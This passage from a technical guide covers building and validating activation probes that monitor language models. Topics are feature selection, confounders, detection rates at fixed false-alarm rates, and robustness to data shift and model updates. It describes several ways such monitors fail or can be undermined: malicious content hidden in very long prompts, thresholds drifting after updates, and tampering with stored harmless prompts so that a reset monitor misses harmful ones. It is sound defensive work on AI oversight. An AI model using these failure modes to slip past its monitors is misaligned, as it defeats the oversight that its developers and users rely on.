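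Das and Kempe show that γ is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue of the candidates' correlation matrix. In this example that eigenvalue is about 0.005, so the bound guarantees greedy selection only 0.5% of the best R². Near-copies also make the eigenvalue small, so the bound can be weak for neurons too. On the real data sets that Das and Kempe examined, γ was much larger than the eigenvalue, which helps explain why greedy selection often works well. A builder who suspects suppressors can test all pairs on a shortlist, which takes 19,900 small regressions for 200 neurons.

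The guarantee applies to R², not to mutual information in nats. If the best set has an R² of 0.9 (1.15 nats), 63% of that R² is 0.57, which is only 0.42 nats.

Zocco and colleagues describe a faster version that treats each candidate's most recently computed gain as an upper limit on its current gain. Each round, it recomputes gains starting with the candidate with the highest limit, and stops once a recomputed gain exceeds the next candidate's limit. Without suppressors, this gives the same result as the full search. In their tests, which chose variables to represent a whole data set rather than to predict a target, it cut computing time by 22% to 94% with almost identical results.

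Another option is to keep many features and use a regularised regression to handle the overlap between them. Tillman and Mossing (2025) did this at OpenAI with a version of ChatGPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by the difference between their class means, kept about 1,000 and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This outperformed probes on the raw activations. When there were few labels, adding a question about the property to the prompt and probing the resulting activations worked even better, but this requires extra computation for every text.

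### Controlling for confounders

A candidate can predict the target only because both depend on something else. Suppose longer problems are harder, so that prompt length has a correlation of −0.6 with the success rate. Neuron A has a correlation of 0.5 with the success rate and −0.8 with length. The partial correlation is the correlation that remains after a linear regression removes length from both variables:

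(r_xy − r_xc r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²)),

where x is the neuron, y the success rate and c the length. For neuron A this is 0.02/0.48, or 0.04. Neuron B has a correlation of only 0.3 with the success rate but none with length, and its partial correlation is 0.375. Controlling for length therefore puts B ahead of A.

The chain rule expresses this in terms of information:

I(X,C;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C).

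The last term is the information the neuron adds once the length is known. For jointly Gaussian variables, it equals the Gaussian formula with the partial correlation in place of ρ, which gives 0.0009 nats for A and 0.076 nats for B. If the variables are not jointly Gaussian, the formula is still a lower bound when the target is a linear function of the confounders plus independent Gaussian noise, but a Gaussian target alone no longer guarantees this.

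#### How much a probe adds to the model's own confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied such a control to linear probes that predict a model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. A monitor could use the model's confidence instead of a probe. Confidence is the probability of the model's most likely next token, which any monitor can read from the output.

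In the smallest GPT-2 model, the rank correlation between the probe and the loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for confidence and the length of the activation vector. Treated as Gaussian correlations, these values correspond to roughly 0.15 and 0.04 nats of mutual information. Across 14 models, the controls removed an average of 60% of the correlation, ranging from 44% to 76%.

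The controls also changed the order of the models. Qwen 2.5 7B had a higher correlation than GPT-2 before the controls (0.650) but a lower one after them (0.240). In Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the running example, only 0.093 remained. These results are for loss on Wikipedia text and may differ for the success rate on mathematics problems. Still, a builder who uses Llama 3.1 8B should not assume that a probe with a high correlation adds information beyond the model's confidence.

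A partial correlation of 0.289 is also less useful in practice than it seems. Carmichael defined errors as tokens with a loss above the median and let the probe and the confidence monitor each flag 20% of tokens. The errors that the GPT-2 probe caught and the confidence monitor missed made up 14.9% of all errors. A random ranking would have reached 13.0% just by flagging different tokens from the confidence monitor.

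*Detection Without Correction* (2026) also found that confidence detected hallucinations better than activation probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. But the probes worked before the model had generated any text. A fair comparison therefore uses only information available at the same moment. A monitor that predicts success from the prompt can be fairly compared with predictions from prompt length and topic, but not with the model's confidence in its finished answer.

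Whether the builder should control for a variable depends on why it matters. If the monitor can read the variable with little compute, as with prompt length, an activation is worth reading only for the information it adds. If the variable predicts the target only in the sample, perhaps because all the malicious examples come from one website, the builder has to control for it or collect better data. Otherwise the monitor will fail when that correlation disappears.

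### Information the model does not use

The network may not use the information that an activation carries. In *Detection Without Correction*, probes detected hallucinations, but steering (adding the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs) corrected none of them in any of seven models.

*Legible Failures* (2026) had more success with errors in which a model mixes up which items in the prompt belong together. Its repair changed the activations only when a probe's prediction differed from the model's answer, and it raised accuracy in all eight models. The builder can't tell from the score alone which of these outcomes to expect, and needs to run an intervention to find out.

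A monitor can use information that the network itself doesn't depend on. But further training can remove such information without making the model worse, so a good candidate in one version of a model may be useless in the next. Carmichael followed two Pythia models through training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the partial correlation was 0.314 after 1,000 steps and 0.106 at the end, although the model had become much better at predicting text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was still 0.246 at the end.

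### From information to detection

More information doesn't always make a monitor more accurate. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading a model's written reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the information the reasoning adds about the monitored property beyond the prompt. The same argument applies when activations replace the reasoning and the monitor's existing inputs replace the prompt.

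This is an upper limit on accuracy, and it can't be calculated from a score that is only a lower bound on I. Accuracy also may not improve at all. Suppose 1% of requests are malicious, and a neuron's activation can raise the probability that a request is malicious to at most 20%. The most accurate guess is still "harmless" every time, so the neuron adds nothing to accuracy, but it would be very useful for deciding which requests to examine.

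For rare properties, a better measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as the share of malicious requests that the monitor flags when it also flags 1% of harmless ones. Ranking neurons by this rate can reverse their order under ρ. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each have a standard normal activation on harmless requests. On malicious requests, A's activation is always higher by 2, while B's is higher by 6 on 60% of them and unchanged on the rest.

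| With balanced classes | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 37% | 60% |

Neuron A scores better on both correlation and area under the curve, but neuron B catches far more malicious requests. The threshold depends only on the upper tail of the harmless activations, whereas those two measures depend on the whole distribution.

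### When the data or the model changes

A ranking computed on one sample may not hold on different data. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the monitors that Google deployed for Gemini, found that changes in the data were the main difficulty. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, some of around a million tokens, because a short malicious passage has almost no effect on an average over so many tokens.

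A probe that instead used the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3% of the long attacks. But probes that take a maximum have more chances to raise a false alarm on a long prompt, and one such probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Ranking layers on short prompts would not have revealed either problem.

Smaller changes can matter too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one set of mathematics problems, MATH, and tested them on another, GSM8K. Standard probes reached an area under the ROC curve of only 0.63, while probes that used each activation's similarity to a set of reference examples reached 0.75. But in all six models in *Legible Failures*, the probes kept their advantage over the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed.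 They kept it in five of the six with two changes at once.

Updating the model can also make a fixed threshold unreliable. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe or the threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.006 in any test.

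An update can shift all scores by a similar amount. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. Such a shift changes neither the order of the prompts nor ρ, so recomputing the ranking after an update would not reveal the higher false-alarm rate.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) proposes mapping the new activations back to the old ones, which requires no labels. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the paper's own criteria, which are based on the area under the curve. Shire and Kim tested the same idea and found it preserved the area under the curve, but with one type of map the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target.

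### A checklist for the chosen signals

The final test should resemble the monitor's actual use. If the target is continuous, the builder first has to turn it into an event, such as succeeding on fewer than three of ten attempts.

1. Decide what counts as one alarm and how many false alarms are acceptable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that this choice is part of any claim about a monitor. A false-alarm rate of 1% per message, for example, becomes 18% for a conversation of 20 messages if the errors are independent.
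2. Set the threshold on harmless examples that played no part in choosing or fitting the signals. With 1,000 examples and a target of 1%, only ten lie above the threshold, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 examples the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.
3. Measure the detection rate on separate positive examples and report its margin of error. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 malicious requests, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%.
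4. Compare the monitor with cheap alternatives at the same false-alarm rate, including prompt length, the model's confidence if it is available in time, and a probe on a middle layer. Then remove each signal in turn, and drop it for good if the detection rate stays the same.
5. Repeat the test on data that differ from the training data, without changing the threshold. Tillman and Mossing trained on English texts and tested on other languages, and did the same with conversations and other texts. Long prompts and known jailbreaks are also worth including. Report the worst result as well as the average.
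6. Calculate how many alarms will be real. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a monitor with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1% is wrong in 94% of its alarms. A second, more expensive check can then be worthwhile. Kramár and colleagues passed only the uncertain cases to a language model, which gave fewer errors than using that language model for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost.
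7. After every model update, run the stored harmless prompts again and reset the threshold. Then measure the detection rate again on labelled positive examples, since the new threshold restores only the false-alarm rate. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the reset monitor caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.
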